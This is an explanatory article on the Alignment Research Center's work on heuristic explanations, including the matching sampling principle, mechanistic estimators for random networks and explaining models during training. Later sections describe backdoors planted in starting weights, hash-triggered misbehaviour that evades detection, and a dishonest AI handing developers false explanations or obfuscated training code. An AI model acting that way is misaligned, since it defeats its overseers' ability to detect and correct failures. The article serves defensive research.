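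These results are exact only for infinitely wide networks. Real networks have extra dependencies, which shrink in proportion to 1/width but can grow with depth. The width generally has to grow exponentially with the depth to keep these dependencies smaller than the correlations. A network of width n can therefore have only about log n layers, and Dunbar and Aaronson can show only that the remaining dependence shrinks as a power of n. In reversible circuits of polynomial size, the remaining dependence is exponentially small. Dunbar and Aaronson think a neural network might need exponential width to match this.

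The conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and about log n layers. The coincidence is that none of the 2<sup>n</sup> inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. The conditions on V and π are the same as before.

As written, however, this property isn't rare. On any one input, the n outputs are all negative with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>, and there are 2<sup>n</sup> inputs, so on average one input breaks the property. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property. The conjecture would require V to have working advice for all of them, but it allows at most 1% of random networks to have any. Restricting the property to the first half of the outputs would fix this. About 2<sup>n/2</sup> inputs would then break it on average, and under the same independence assumption a random network would have the property with probability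 about e<sup>−2<sup>n/2</sup></sup>.

Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. Their networks are closer to the systems ARC cares about than reversible circuits are, but they are untrained.

### Reasons for belief and doubt

The main argument for ARC's conjecture is the one Gowers made about π. A circuit with no special structure is so unlikely to have the property P that we should never see one that does, so a circuit that has P must have structure. In ARC's experiments, researchers picked small reversible circuits at random from those with the property, and could immediately see from looking at the circuit why it had the property.

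This is encouraging but weak evidence. For n = 3, a random rearrangement has the property about once in 10,000 tries, so deep circuits of that size should sometimes have it by chance. The conjecture is about large circuits, where a random rearrangement is far less likely to have the property and structure could be much harder to see.

According to ARC, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One reason for doubt is that a single efficient V has to recognise every kind of structure that could produce the property. Mathematicians keep finding new kinds of argument, and it isn't clear that one formal language could express all of them briefly. ARC answers the objections from Gödel's theorem and computational irreducibility by saying that it chose P so that not even one large circuit would satisfy it by chance.

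Obfuscated circuits aren't counterexamples, because their advice exists even when nobody can feasibly find it.

The conjecture would be hard to refute. It would be true if NP equalled coNP, so refuting it would also prove that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ. A refutation would have to show indirectly that every possible V fails on some circuits. An explicit series of circuits, with a proof that they all have the property, would not be enough, because V could include a proof checker. The general proof, with a few details filled in, would then serve as short advice for every circuit in the series.

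ARC suspects the conjecture can't be proved either. A proof would probably have to show that no large circuit has the property by pure chance. Such a coincidence is extremely implausible, but the standard axioms may not be enough to rule it out. ARC still hopes to find a specific V that probably works, even if nobody can ever prove it does.

AI systems settled many famous problems in 2026, but no proof or refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture had appeared by early December. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that an internal OpenAI model had produced by 7 October, including one on the unique games conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximation. None of the groups' titles mentions the no-coincidence conjecture or whether NP equals coNP.

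ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture turned out to be false. Dunbar and Aaronson would take a disproof as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models. A disproof alone wouldn't support that, because the conjecture would be false even if each V missed only a few strange circuits, or if some circuits needed advice slightly longer than any polynomial. Neither would show that ordinary training produces networks without explanations.

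A proof of the conjecture would also leave a lot undone, because the conjecture provides no way to find the advice that V needs. Dunbar and Aaronson write that an accurate verifier would be evidence that rare behaviour creates detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible, but V can detect this structure only with the advice. ARC had already stopped working directly on the conjecture when Neyman published it.

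## 2025 and 2026: matching random sampling instead of explaining everything

ARC spent years trying to define a good heuristic estimator without a test for whether one was good enough. In 2025 it adopted random sampling as the test. Anyone can run a network on random inputs and average the outputs, and the likely error of that average depends in a simple way on the number of runs. An estimator that works from the network's internals only has to do at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC calls the claim that this is always possible the matching sampling principle (MSP).

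According to *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, ARC's earlier experiments used methods that read the internals of small language models to estimate the probability of rare outputs. These methods did better than plain sampling but worse than more refined kinds of sampling. ARC then turned to simpler networks with random weights.

### What the principle requires

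Suppose a network with parameters θ takes a context c and a random input x, and outputs a number M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x). The task is to estimate the average output over all x. If we run the network on N random inputs, the expected squared error of the sample average is the variance of the output divided by N. We write ε<sup>2</sup> for 1/N.

The MSP states that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator G with the following property. For every θ there is an advice string π, at most proportional in length to θ, such that G takes no longer than about N runs of the network and satisfies

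$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

For example, if the output is "yes" half the time, estimating that rate from 10,000 runs gives a typical error of half a percentage point. G has to be about as accurate in the time those runs would take.

The context c rules out a trivial solution. Without it, π could state the network's average output and G could copy it. With it, G needs a different estimate for each c, and π is too short to list them all. The guarantee is only an average over random c, because c could be the code of an arbitrary program. π can't depend on c, so it can't describe how that program works, and ARC thinks it would be unreasonable to require an accurate estimate for every such program.

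The average-case MSP leaves out θ and π and puts the whole network into c. It states that for any architecture and level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. These networks contain no learned structure, so the estimator gets no advice. In the worst case, someone may have chosen θ to be as misleading as possible, and the estimator depends on the advice π. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a document about ARC's plans, adds the case of trained networks, where a program has to learn the advice during training with the same computing budget as the training.

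"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition, but the principle would be trivial without that requirement, because random sampling itself would satisfy it. ARC applies its informal rule to the parts of a network as well as the whole. An estimator can't treat two neurons as correlated just because their activations varied together on 100 sampled inputs, even if it drew those samples from its own calculated model of an earlier layer.

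ARC's argument for the principle is that if sampling can detect a pattern, the pattern should have a cause that advice can describe. Take a circuit with 100 input bits that should output 1 half the time by a simple heuristic argument, but does so only 49% of the time. About 10,000 random runs are enough to detect the difference. The cause might be that several gates share inputs, which the advice can include. Or perhaps only the first 10 input bits affect the output. The circuit then has only 1,024 cases, and a 1-point gap is as unremarkable as getting 49% heads in 1,024 coin flips. The gap has no further cause, but if the advice identifies the 10 bits, the estimator can check every case.

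This circuit also shows why ARC doesn't expect to always beat sampling by much. With time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check half the cases and count each of the others as a half. If the outputs behave like coin flips, its expected squared error is 1/8,192, a quarter of the 1/2,048 expected from 512 random runs. Analyzing the circuit further wouldn't reduce the error, because the unchecked cases have no pattern. ARC hopes for much larger gains on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

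### Dividing by 2<sup>30</sup> instead of by m

ARC illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with the Liouville function λ. It equals +1 for a whole number with an even number of prime factors and −1 for one with an odd number, counting repeated factors. For example, λ(12) is −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The quantity to estimate is the average

$$S=\frac{1}{2^{30}}\sum_{i=1}^{2^{30}}\lambda(i).$$

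Suppose we calculate λ for m = 1,000 random numbers and get +1 for 520 of them and −1 for 480, a total of 40. The sample mean is 40/1,000, or 0.04, which is a good estimate only if the other numbers resemble these. A mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that λ is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. The 1,000 results therefore don't change its estimate for any other number, which stays at 0. Its estimate of the mean is 40/2<sup>30</sup>, or about 0.00000004.

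The second method is still mechanistic even though the 1,000 numbers are chosen at random. A mechanistic estimator can examine a random selection, as long as its estimate doesn't depend on assuming that everything else is similar to what it examined.

If the values behave like coin flips, S is typically around 0.00003, while the sample mean has a typical error of about 0.03, so the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times closer. But if λ were +1 everywhere, the sample mean would be exactly right and the mechanistic estimate would be almost as wrong as possible. ARC holds that a failure like this always has a reason, and that an estimator could use the reason as advice.

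ARC noted that the first presumption is a theorem and that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Strictly, the hypothesis implies only that the sum up to N grows more slowly than N<sup>1/2+δ</sup> for every δ above 0, which is the consequence that matters here. This consequence became a theorem after ARC wrote, when Alpöge gave a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalized form in November 2026.

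Advice could also supply a small pattern. George Pólya noticed in 1919 that, among the numbers up to any given point, those with an even count of prime factors never seemed to outnumber those with an odd count. They first do so at 906,150,257. A heuristic argument based on the Riemann zeta function predicts that the sum is about −0.68√N on average, or about −22,000 for N = 2<sup>30</sup>. That moves the estimate of S from 0 to about −0.00002. Sampling would need more than two billion draws to detect such a small bias, more than the number of terms in the sum.

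### An estimator for wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* applies the average-case principle to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest common kind of neural network. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies an activation function to each sum. ARC's networks have n units in every layer. Each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and each network input from one with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator takes a particular network's weights and an error tolerance, and returns an estimate of each output's average without running the network.

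Cumulant propagation tracks the means and covariances of units, along with relationships among larger groups of them (higher cumulants), up to a maximum group size K. It starts with the inputs, whose cumulants are known exactly. Multiplying by the weights is easy because the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, and similar exact rules apply to covariances and higher cumulants.

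The algorithm makes its approximations at the activation function. In the first layer, each unit's total follows a bell curve with variance about 2, so its average after ReLU is about 0.56. Totals in later layers are only approximately bell-shaped, so the algorithm replaces the activation function with the polynomial that best fits it for inputs that follow a bell curve with the estimated mean and variance. It then uses this polynomial to calculate the new cumulants from the old ones.

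The covariance between two different units after activation is a sum of terms containing the first, second, third and higher powers of their covariance before activation. In a network of width 256, the covariance before activation is typically around 1/16. Its third power is about 1/4,000, so the algorithm can leave out the later terms.

The same shortcut fails when a unit is paired with itself, because the unit's variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The algorithm therefore approximates the powers of each unit's output separately. For odd K, it also tracks one extra number that summarizes the next order of cumulants. With these two changes, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n<sup>K</sup>, whereas without them it doesn't shrink as the width grows.

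Sampling takes time proportional to n<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> to reach a mean squared error of about ε<sup>2</sup> at a fixed depth. ARC proved that its basic algorithm is at least as fast, up to a constant factor. A version that compresses the largest tables of cumulants takes time proportional to n/ε<sup>2</sup>, if ε<sup>2</sup> is at most about 1/n<sup>2</sup>. The proofs cover only polynomial activation functions, so they don't apply directly to ReLU, though ARC expects them to extend.

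ARC tested the algorithms on ReLU networks, using 2<sup>34</sup> random runs (about 17 billion) to find the true averages. At width 256, the compressed versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

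The advantage is larger for rare events. ARC changed the last activation function so that each unit outputs 1 if its total is above 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average a probability. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. For a probability of 1.8 in a million, which is 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, the typical sampling error is about ten times the probability itself, so guessing zero would be more accurate. The algorithm had an error under 30% of the true probability, and it beat the other methods ARC tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

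This is direct evidence that a method can estimate an event it has never observed. But these networks were random, so nobody had trained or designed them to hide anything.

Cumulant propagation can estimate that the average of a square is negative, which violated one of ARC's requirements in 2022. Under the MSP, only the size of the error matters, so ARC can now tolerate this flaw.

### Other problems and outside tests

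ARC's first success with the MSP was in estimating the probability that a random point on a high-dimensional sphere is on the chosen side of every one of several random planes through the sphere's centre. The algorithm adds one plane at a time and approximates the result with a low-degree polynomial after each step to keep the calculation manageable. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes this method of alternating exact and simplifying steps, and extends it to problems including permanents of random grids of zeros and ones.

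ARC also solved the problem of estimating the probability that a random assignment of the variables satisfies a random logical formula. Computing this probability exactly is #P-hard in general, but an estimator can match sampling on random formulas because it only has to be accurate on average, and only to the precision that sampling would reach.

In late 2025, ARC listed random transformers and random recurrent networks as open problems. Recurrent networks use the same weights at every step, so ARC expects them to be much harder than MLPs. They can also carry out any computation, and interesting structure is more likely to arise in them by chance.

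ARC acknowledged that its methods break down on even ordinary MLPs as the networks get deeper. In 2026, ARC and the company AIcrowd launched a public contest to improve the methods. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithm to be mechanistic.

The first main phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, explains part of the reason. In these networks, an error in the estimated mean passes from layer to layer at almost full strength, so errors accumulate over the 32 layers. In one set of tests, the gain from ARC's method with K = 3 fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. With K = 4, the method ran out of memory.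 The survey covers only published methods, and the leading teams published nothing.

Some entries combined mechanistic estimation with random sampling. One contestant estimated the average activity at layer 6 mechanistically and used that estimate to correct for an unrepresentative sample, which reduced the squared error by a factor of 2.39.

For the second phase, the organizers used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. In September, before that phase closed, 504aldo's *Everything we tried* described an entry ranked about tenth that used cumulant propagation with K = 3 and about a quarter of the allowed computation.

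A rough calculation fits these results. ARC conjectures that the squared error of cumulant propagation, relative to the variance of the output, is at most about (L/n)<sup>K</sup> times a constant that depends on K, where L is the number of hidden layers. If we ignore the constant and set K = 3, this gives 1/512 for the first phase and about 1/262,000 for the second. Both phases allowed enough computation for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs, so sampling would have a relative squared error of about 1/65,000. Sampling should therefore be more accurate in the first phase, and cumulant propagation in the second.

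The MSP is a claim that some good estimator exists, not that ARC has found one, so the contest doesn't refute it. But the contest shows that the work is unfinished even for random networks.

### Why hardness still matters

Matching sampling is much easier than detecting everything that might be hidden in a circuit. The earlier circuit C<sub>y</sub> outputs 1 only if its input is a seed that produces the string y. If y has exactly one 128-bit seed, the true probability of outputting 1 is 2<sup>−128</sup>. An estimator that always returns 0 has a squared error of 2<sup>−256</sup>, while N random runs have an expected squared error of about 2<sup>−128</sup>/N. Zero is therefore the better estimate until N reaches 2<sup>128</sup>. So C<sub>y</sub> is not a counterexample to the MSP, but it shows that an estimator can match sampling and still miss a hidden trigger completely.

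The problem becomes hard again when an estimator must work for every circuit without advice. In the simplest version, the task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1, to within 10 percentage points. A thousand random runs will almost certainly achieve this. The central problem of derandomization, the study of how to replace coin flips with deterministic computation, is whether an efficient deterministic program can do the same for every circuit.

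The problem is central because it covers every efficient randomized method for answering a yes-or-no question. For any given question, we can turn the method into a circuit that takes the method's coin flips as input and outputs its answer. If the method is right at least two-thirds of the time, we can find the right answer by estimating how often the circuit outputs 1 to within 10 percentage points.

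Most complexity theorists expect that deterministic methods can match random sampling. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that they can if some problem solvable in exponential time requires exponentially large circuits. Their proof uses a pseudorandom generator whose seed is short enough for a program to try every possible value. With a 20-bit seed, the program would run the circuit on about a million strings and average the results. Unlike a cryptographic generator, this one may take longer to run than the circuit whose average is being estimated.

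That would solve the problem, but it wouldn't be mechanistic, because the program would still rely on the circuit behaving on all other inputs as it does on the chosen strings.

A deterministic mechanistic estimator that matched sampling on every circuit without advice would therefore solve the derandomization problem. It would also have to get its answers from each circuit's structure. Obfuscation hides that structure without affecting sampling, which suggests that no efficient estimator can match sampling on every circuit this way. This isn't a theorem, because nobody has defined "mechanistic" precisely enough to prove one.

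The average-case MSP avoids this conflict at feasible budgets because unusual circuits hardly affect the average, but they do matter at very large budgets. ARC considers an estimator for random programs, each limited to a million steps to avoid undecidability. A particular program of b bits is one of 2<sup>b</sup>, so its squared error can be up to 2<sup>b</sup> times the average. Once the budget is well above 2<sup>b</sup> runs, the guarantee requires the estimator to be accurate even on that program, however carefully somebody designed it. ARC thinks such an estimator would probably have to search systematically for structure, which doesn't contradict cryptography because the budget is exponential.

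Trained networks are also unusual compared with random ones. ARC's algorithm starts from bell curves and tracks the simplest departures from them, but training can make specific complicated departures important. ARC suspects that the algorithm could be given advice identifying these complicated departures. One idea is for the advice to describe a more structured way of generating random weights, under which the trained weights would look typical. This would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one, and the description would be a compressed form of the weights.

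ARC doesn't think this idea works quite as stated, and its example again involves cryptography. Suppose a network applies a one-way function to its stored weights and uses the result as its real weights. The result could have a simple pattern even if the stored weights look random. Useful advice would then have to compress the result rather than the stored weights.

### Advice plus a computing budget

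By 2026, ARC had replaced its single estimator with a family of estimators G<sub>m</sub>(X | π), where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the advice and m is the computing budget. The advice describes the network's structure when the network is highly structured, and can be empty when X comes from a random network. ARC hopes that a network with a trillion parameters has a single explanation, roughly as large as the network, that helps answer typical questions about it.

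In the circuit where only 10 of the 100 input bits matter, π identifies those 10 bits and m determines how many of the 1,024 cases the estimator can check. A network's behaviour has an enormous amount of unstructured detail like these cases. ARC no longer wants π to contain that detail, and the estimator can work out more of it as m grows.

This changed what ARC thinks it has to explain. In 2025 it expected to accept some facts inside a computation, such as a chess program's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns, as regularities that need no further explanation. But then it was hard to see why "the model tells the truth" shouldn't be treated the same way. ARC now wants to explain everything a purely computational system does, and to rely on observation only for facts about real-world data. For example, it should be possible to predict how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chances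 against a particular opponent more accurately than by playing as many games as the same computing budget allows.

A guarantee about typical questions doesn't cover a carefully chosen one. Among 2<sup>n</sup> equally likely questions, a single one could have 2<sup>n</sup> times the average squared error, and n bits are enough to pick it out. ARC therefore allows about n further bits of advice for such a question. For C<sub>y</sub>, a 128-bit seed determines the string y, so the 128 extra bits of advice can be the seed, if someone still has it.

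The MSP doesn't require the estimator to check its advice either. The advice may be, for instance, that a network's average output is unusually high because somebody tried many networks and kept the most extreme one. ARC considered requiring advice that the estimator can verify, but that would multiply the estimator's allowed time by the number of parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical. The estimator therefore depends on the source of its advice, because false advice could produce a confident but wrong estimate.

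In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano makes a stronger conjecture that, for every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra computation than the best empirical method does. So far, the evidence comes mainly from random instances, where the advice is empty. In a comment on the same post, Christiano acknowledges that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining the tiny models in its AlgZoo collection would be a huge milestone.

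## 2022 to 2026: recording structure while a model is trained

According to the matching sampling principle, good advice exists for every trained network. But the principle provides no way to find that advice, and a search that starts from the finished weights can fail if somebody has obfuscated them. ARC therefore proposes that a second program build the explanation during training, using information the trainer already has: the network's starting weights, its data and every intermediate version.

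### Why explaining might cost no more than training

In late 2022, ARC argued that this second program might need no more computation than the training itself. If researchers had a formal definition of an explanation and a fast program for scoring candidates, finding a good explanation would be a search problem, much like finding good weights. ARC's example is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and the correlation between the words "happy" and "smile". If the explanation is no larger than the network, an automatic search might find one made of up to 175 billion numbers.

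If developers found the network by trying every possible string of k bits, they tried at most 2<sup>k</sup> candidates. Finding an explanation of at most k bits the same way takes no more tries.

A more realistic method is local search, which makes small random changes to the weights and keeps those that help. Suppose there is a good explanation of the network before one of these changes. If the explanation needs no larger a change than the network did, random trial should find the updated explanation as quickly as it found the change to the network. Repeating this at every step would produce an explanation of the finished network. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates which way to adjust all the weights instead of trying random changes. ARC thought it very plausible that an argument for local search would carry over to gradient descent, but didn't work out the details.

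The argument from exhaustive search depends heavily on the explanation's length. If a network takes 100 bits and its explanation takes 200, trying every explanation could take 2<sup>100</sup> times as long as trying every network. ARC's later definitions allow advice several times as long as the network, so the argument doesn't cover them. Length matters less for gradient descent, where doubling the number of parameters roughly doubles the computation per step.

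ARC also gave an example in which the explanation is longer than the thing it explains. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a fixed rule. The rule takes perhaps 200 bits to specify, but the reason for some correlation between cells might be a pattern of 250 cells. One such pattern is the glider, a small shape that travels across the grid. Gliders can cause a large correlation only if they often appear by chance in a random grid, so a search that examines as many random cells as the simulation contains should find them too. ARC's conjecture therefore includes the computation needed to run the system as well as the computation needed to find it.

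ARC had neither a clear counterexample to this conjecture nor a strong argument for it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano finds some encouragement in the history of mathematics. Mathematicians working by hand have discovered thousands of interesting phenomena and reliably explained them, so gradient descent might also be able to explain the more complex things it discovers.

However, some explanations took much longer to find than the phenomena they explain, as with Chebyshev's bias. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), by a former ARC researcher, adds the example of the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of 4, a square grid with that many rows can be filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC's researchers had found no simple argument for it.

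### Train and explain

In 2025, ARC turned the idea into a version of the matching sampling principle that it calls "train and explain". A training algorithm T converts a string of random bits s into trained weights. The bits determine the starting weights and the training data used at each step. An explaining algorithm E receives the same bits and produces the advice π in at most a fixed multiple of T's running time. The estimator, given this advice, must do as well as sampling when performance is averaged over s. E can rerun T from the same bits, so it has access to everything that happens during training.

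If E takes exactly as long as T, training and explaining a network takes twice as long as training it alone. ARC considers the extra time small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. Christiano says ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

The conjecture is that *for every* T there is some suitable E, so E can depend on T. If T inserts a fixed obfuscated program into every network, E could have the explanation of that program built in. The conjecture could therefore be true even if nobody who is given T can write E.

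The first trained network that ARC seriously attempted had a very wide hidden layer. Training changes only the weights out of that layer and leaves the random weights into it fixed. A polynomial in the inputs closely approximates the total that reaches the output unit, and the advice consists of the polynomial's coefficients. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of the trained weights, so E can update it after every training step.

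The estimator then has to calculate the mean, variance and higher cumulants of this total from the coefficients, each of which is an infinite sum. In November 2025, ARC could approximate the sums by brute force if the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input, and was still working on a faster method for other cases. This is a limited test of recording structure during training, because the network has no hidden structure and anyone could also calculate the coefficients from the finished weights.

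### Adding each new fact to the advice

In 2026, ARC compared its plan to a proof by induction. The base case is a network with random weights, which ARC's algorithms can handle if it is wide and not too deep. The inductive step is a method for updating the advice after each gradient step so that it still describes the network. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder.

According to a June 2026 overview by one of ARC's researchers, whenever the model learns a fact, the updates should add the same fact to the advice. For example, a model might learn that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. People who don't know about the damage might approve a plan to use the chemicals. An estimator whose advice included the fact would count the damage when it calculated the chance of a catastrophe, and developers could then train the model to lower that estimate.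 The advice would also include rules of thumb, such as which moves to consider in a certain kind of position in the board game Go.

ARC thinks collecting all these facts during training is probably possible, and accepts that doing so is loosely like training a second model that is known to be honest. Developers would probably use the second model to align the first, and then deploy the first.

Most of the computation usually goes into an early stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. The explanation has to start then, before anyone knows which behaviours will matter later. Matolcsi found this daunting. ARC replied in 2026 with its plan for a single explanation that covers all typical questions.

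A complete record of training contains everything that determined the final weights, but E still has to work out what the network learned. Ordinary training has no readable version of the network at any stage, whereas someone who obfuscates a program starts with a readable version and may already have an explanation of it. Each gradient step slightly changes a huge number of weights, and the network may learn a single fact gradually over thousands of steps.

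### Short programs as advice

ARC's best guess is that advice should be a kind of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits.

Complexity alone doesn't measure structure. Suppose each of a million bits is 1 with probability 70%. The shortest program for a typical result has about 881,000 bits, but nearly all of the program only records which bits happened to be 1. The structure is "about 70% ones". Sophistication is meant to measure only the structure. Informally, it is the length of the shortest program that describes a set containing the string, small enough that the string looks like a random member of it. The coin flips and the 70% string both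 have low sophistication.

No program can calculate either quantity for every string, because the definitions put no limit on running time. The time-bounded versions count only programs that finish within a set number of steps. One can calculate these versions by trying every short program, but an efficient method that even roughly measured time-bounded complexity would break pseudorandom generators. A generator's output looks like coin flips, but a short program containing the generator and its seed prints that output quickly. Someone who kept the seed can write that program down.

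This is why ARC connects compression with watching training. A record of how a network was trained is a program for producing it, and may be shorter than the network. ARC's example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, with no training set. A short program containing the game rules and the learning method, plus a random seed, determines every weight in the network.

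But an estimator can't do much with the AlphaZero program, because running it means repeating the entire training. In the compression scheme ARC proposed in 2025, the advice is a program that is much shorter than the network and rebuilds it in time proportional to the network's size. The estimator checks that the program rebuilds the network, then bases its estimate on the program.

ARC therefore suggests a series of programs that starts with the short, slow one and gets longer and faster at each step. The list of final weights would come last, since it is long and takes no time to produce, but it doesn't show any structure. Copies of the half-trained network can't serve as the intermediate programs, because each is as long as the finished network. A useful intermediate program would need to contain general lessons that AlphaZero learned from millions of games, in a form that quickly generates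 most of the detail in its weights. Nobody knows how to write one. ARC calls this part of its agenda half-baked and isn't sure that E would have enough time to find such programs during training.

### What the record contains in four cases

**Structure planted in the starting weights.** If a supplier provides starting weights that already contain hidden structure, the developer's record won't show how it got there, because the record begins with those weights. One of the backdoors that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues described in 2022 works this way. The attacker draws supposedly random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern, then follows the normal training procedure exactly, so a record of that procedure would show no tampering.

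The missing advice is the secret pattern. The training record contains that pattern only if it also covers how the attacker drew the starting weights. Without the pattern, ARC's induction fails at the base case, because the estimator would treat the planted weights as random. Developers can avoid this particular problem by drawing the starting weights themselves.

**A model without its training history.** Matolcsi imagines that ARC finishes its method and takes it to an AI company that is still building on a base model it trained in 2024. Matolcsi thought ARC's position was that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch, which would leave the old one unexplained.

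In this case the advice is missing unless the company kept what it needs to repeat the original training exactly, including the starting weights, the code and the data in the right order. Small differences in how chips round and add numbers can still make a second run diverge from the first. If an exact repeat is possible, E can observe that instead, using about as much compute as the original training. ARC therefore doesn't have to be present when training starts, as long as someone saves the necessary information. Without a training history, explaining the model might still be possible, since ordinary training isn't designed to obfuscate anything, but ARC's argument about the compute required no longer applies.

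Suppose the training algorithm finds a component by brute-force search, trying a million random versions and keeping the one with the highest average output. If the averages follow a bell curve, the chosen version's average will typically be nearly five standard deviations above the mean, although nothing in its structure explains why.

Here the record contains the missing advice, because it shows how many versions there were and how the algorithm chose between them. E can report that the component is an extreme case, and the estimator can adjust for this even though it can't check it. If someone ran the search elsewhere and supplied only the chosen version, the record would contain nothing about the search.

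If one AI trains another by gradient descent, the record covers what the new system learns during training, but not the reasoning behind parts the first AI designed in advance. In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano discusses a similar problem with hand-written chess programs. Someone would have to write part of the explanation by hand, which he conjectures is not much harder than designing the program.

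An AI could likewise write explanations of the parts it designs. But ARC's estimators don't have to check their advice, so a dishonest AI could supply a false explanation. It could also give developers an obfuscated training program. Recording every step of the program might not help, since someone can watch every step of an obfuscated encryption program without learning the key inside. ARC doesn't claim to solve this problem. In its 2026 reply to Matolcsi, it said that even an aligned AI might fail to align the systems it builds, and that ARC would offer such an AI the same techniques it offers human researchers.

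### The missing worked example

The June overview says that ARC doesn't fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type", meaning one where an estimator has to use structure. It says that finding good toy examples could be a huge win and that continued failure to find them would be a huge red flag.

The difficulty arises even in very small networks. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. One of these networks has 10 parameters, takes two numbers, and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its answer depends on a function with six linear pieces, and the network is always right on four of them. On the other two, it gives the two numbers almost exactly equal weight, so it makes mistakes only when they are nearly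 the same. This analysis predicts the error rate with a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

Checking every piece soon becomes impractical because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC more or less understood a network with 32 parameters by exploiting approximate symmetries. It then put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters and 16 hidden units. It found simple roles for five of the units, one of which stores the largest positive number seen before the latest input. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that ARC couldn't untangle, and ARC had no mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy that could compete with sampling.

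ARC did this analysis on the finished weights, and it lacks a method for turning saved training steps into advice. A lost training history can't be the main obstacle for networks this small, because anyone can train a similar network and save every step.

No such method seems to have appeared since June. On 12 November 2026, ARC's blog listed nothing newer than the June overview, and ARC's public contest covers only networks with random weights. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* reported calculating the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, exactly the figure that sampling gave. But sampling would need about 45 billion inputs to reduce its typical error to one in a million, so an exact match suggests that the calculation classified the errors in the same sample. If so, it isn't an independent estimate of the network's accuracy.

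## Whether the limits block practical uses

ARC can't yet explain even a trained network with 432 parameters, so nobody can test directly whether heuristic explanations would make AI systems safer. But we can check which limits apply to each intended use. Undecidability mostly doesn't apply, because it requires something unbounded, such as an AI agent that runs in a loop with no time limit. Cryptographic limits matter more, but some of the most serious obstacles are unrelated to cryptography or undecidability.

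### Estimating the probability of something nobody can find

In low probability estimation, a hash function inside the model can make it infeasible to search for inputs that cause the rare output. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the SHA-256 hash of its prompt begins with 120 zeros. Nobody knows a much faster way to find such a prompt than trial and error, which would take about 10<sup>36</sup> tries. But if we treat the hash as random, we can estimate the probability as 2<sup>−120</sup> per prompt, so the expected number of failures over 10<sup>24</sup> prompts is about a trillionth.

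*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) makes the same point about a model that outputs the hash of its input. The estimate of the failure's probability is good enough to act on and doesn't require an example of the failure.

Treating the hash as random assumes that the prompts people write have no connection to the hash values that cause trouble. A malicious builder could create one. Suppose the model misbehaves when the whole 256-bit hash equals a fixed value, and the builder got that value by hashing a sentence that appears in one prompt in a trillion. Treating the hash as random gives a probability of about 10<sup>−77</sup>, too low by a factor of about 10<sup>65</sup>. To correct this, the estimator would need the sentence as advice, and only the builder has it. So cryptography rules out a general guarantee against rigged hash-like components,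 but it doesn't stop an estimator from handling those that nobody rigged.

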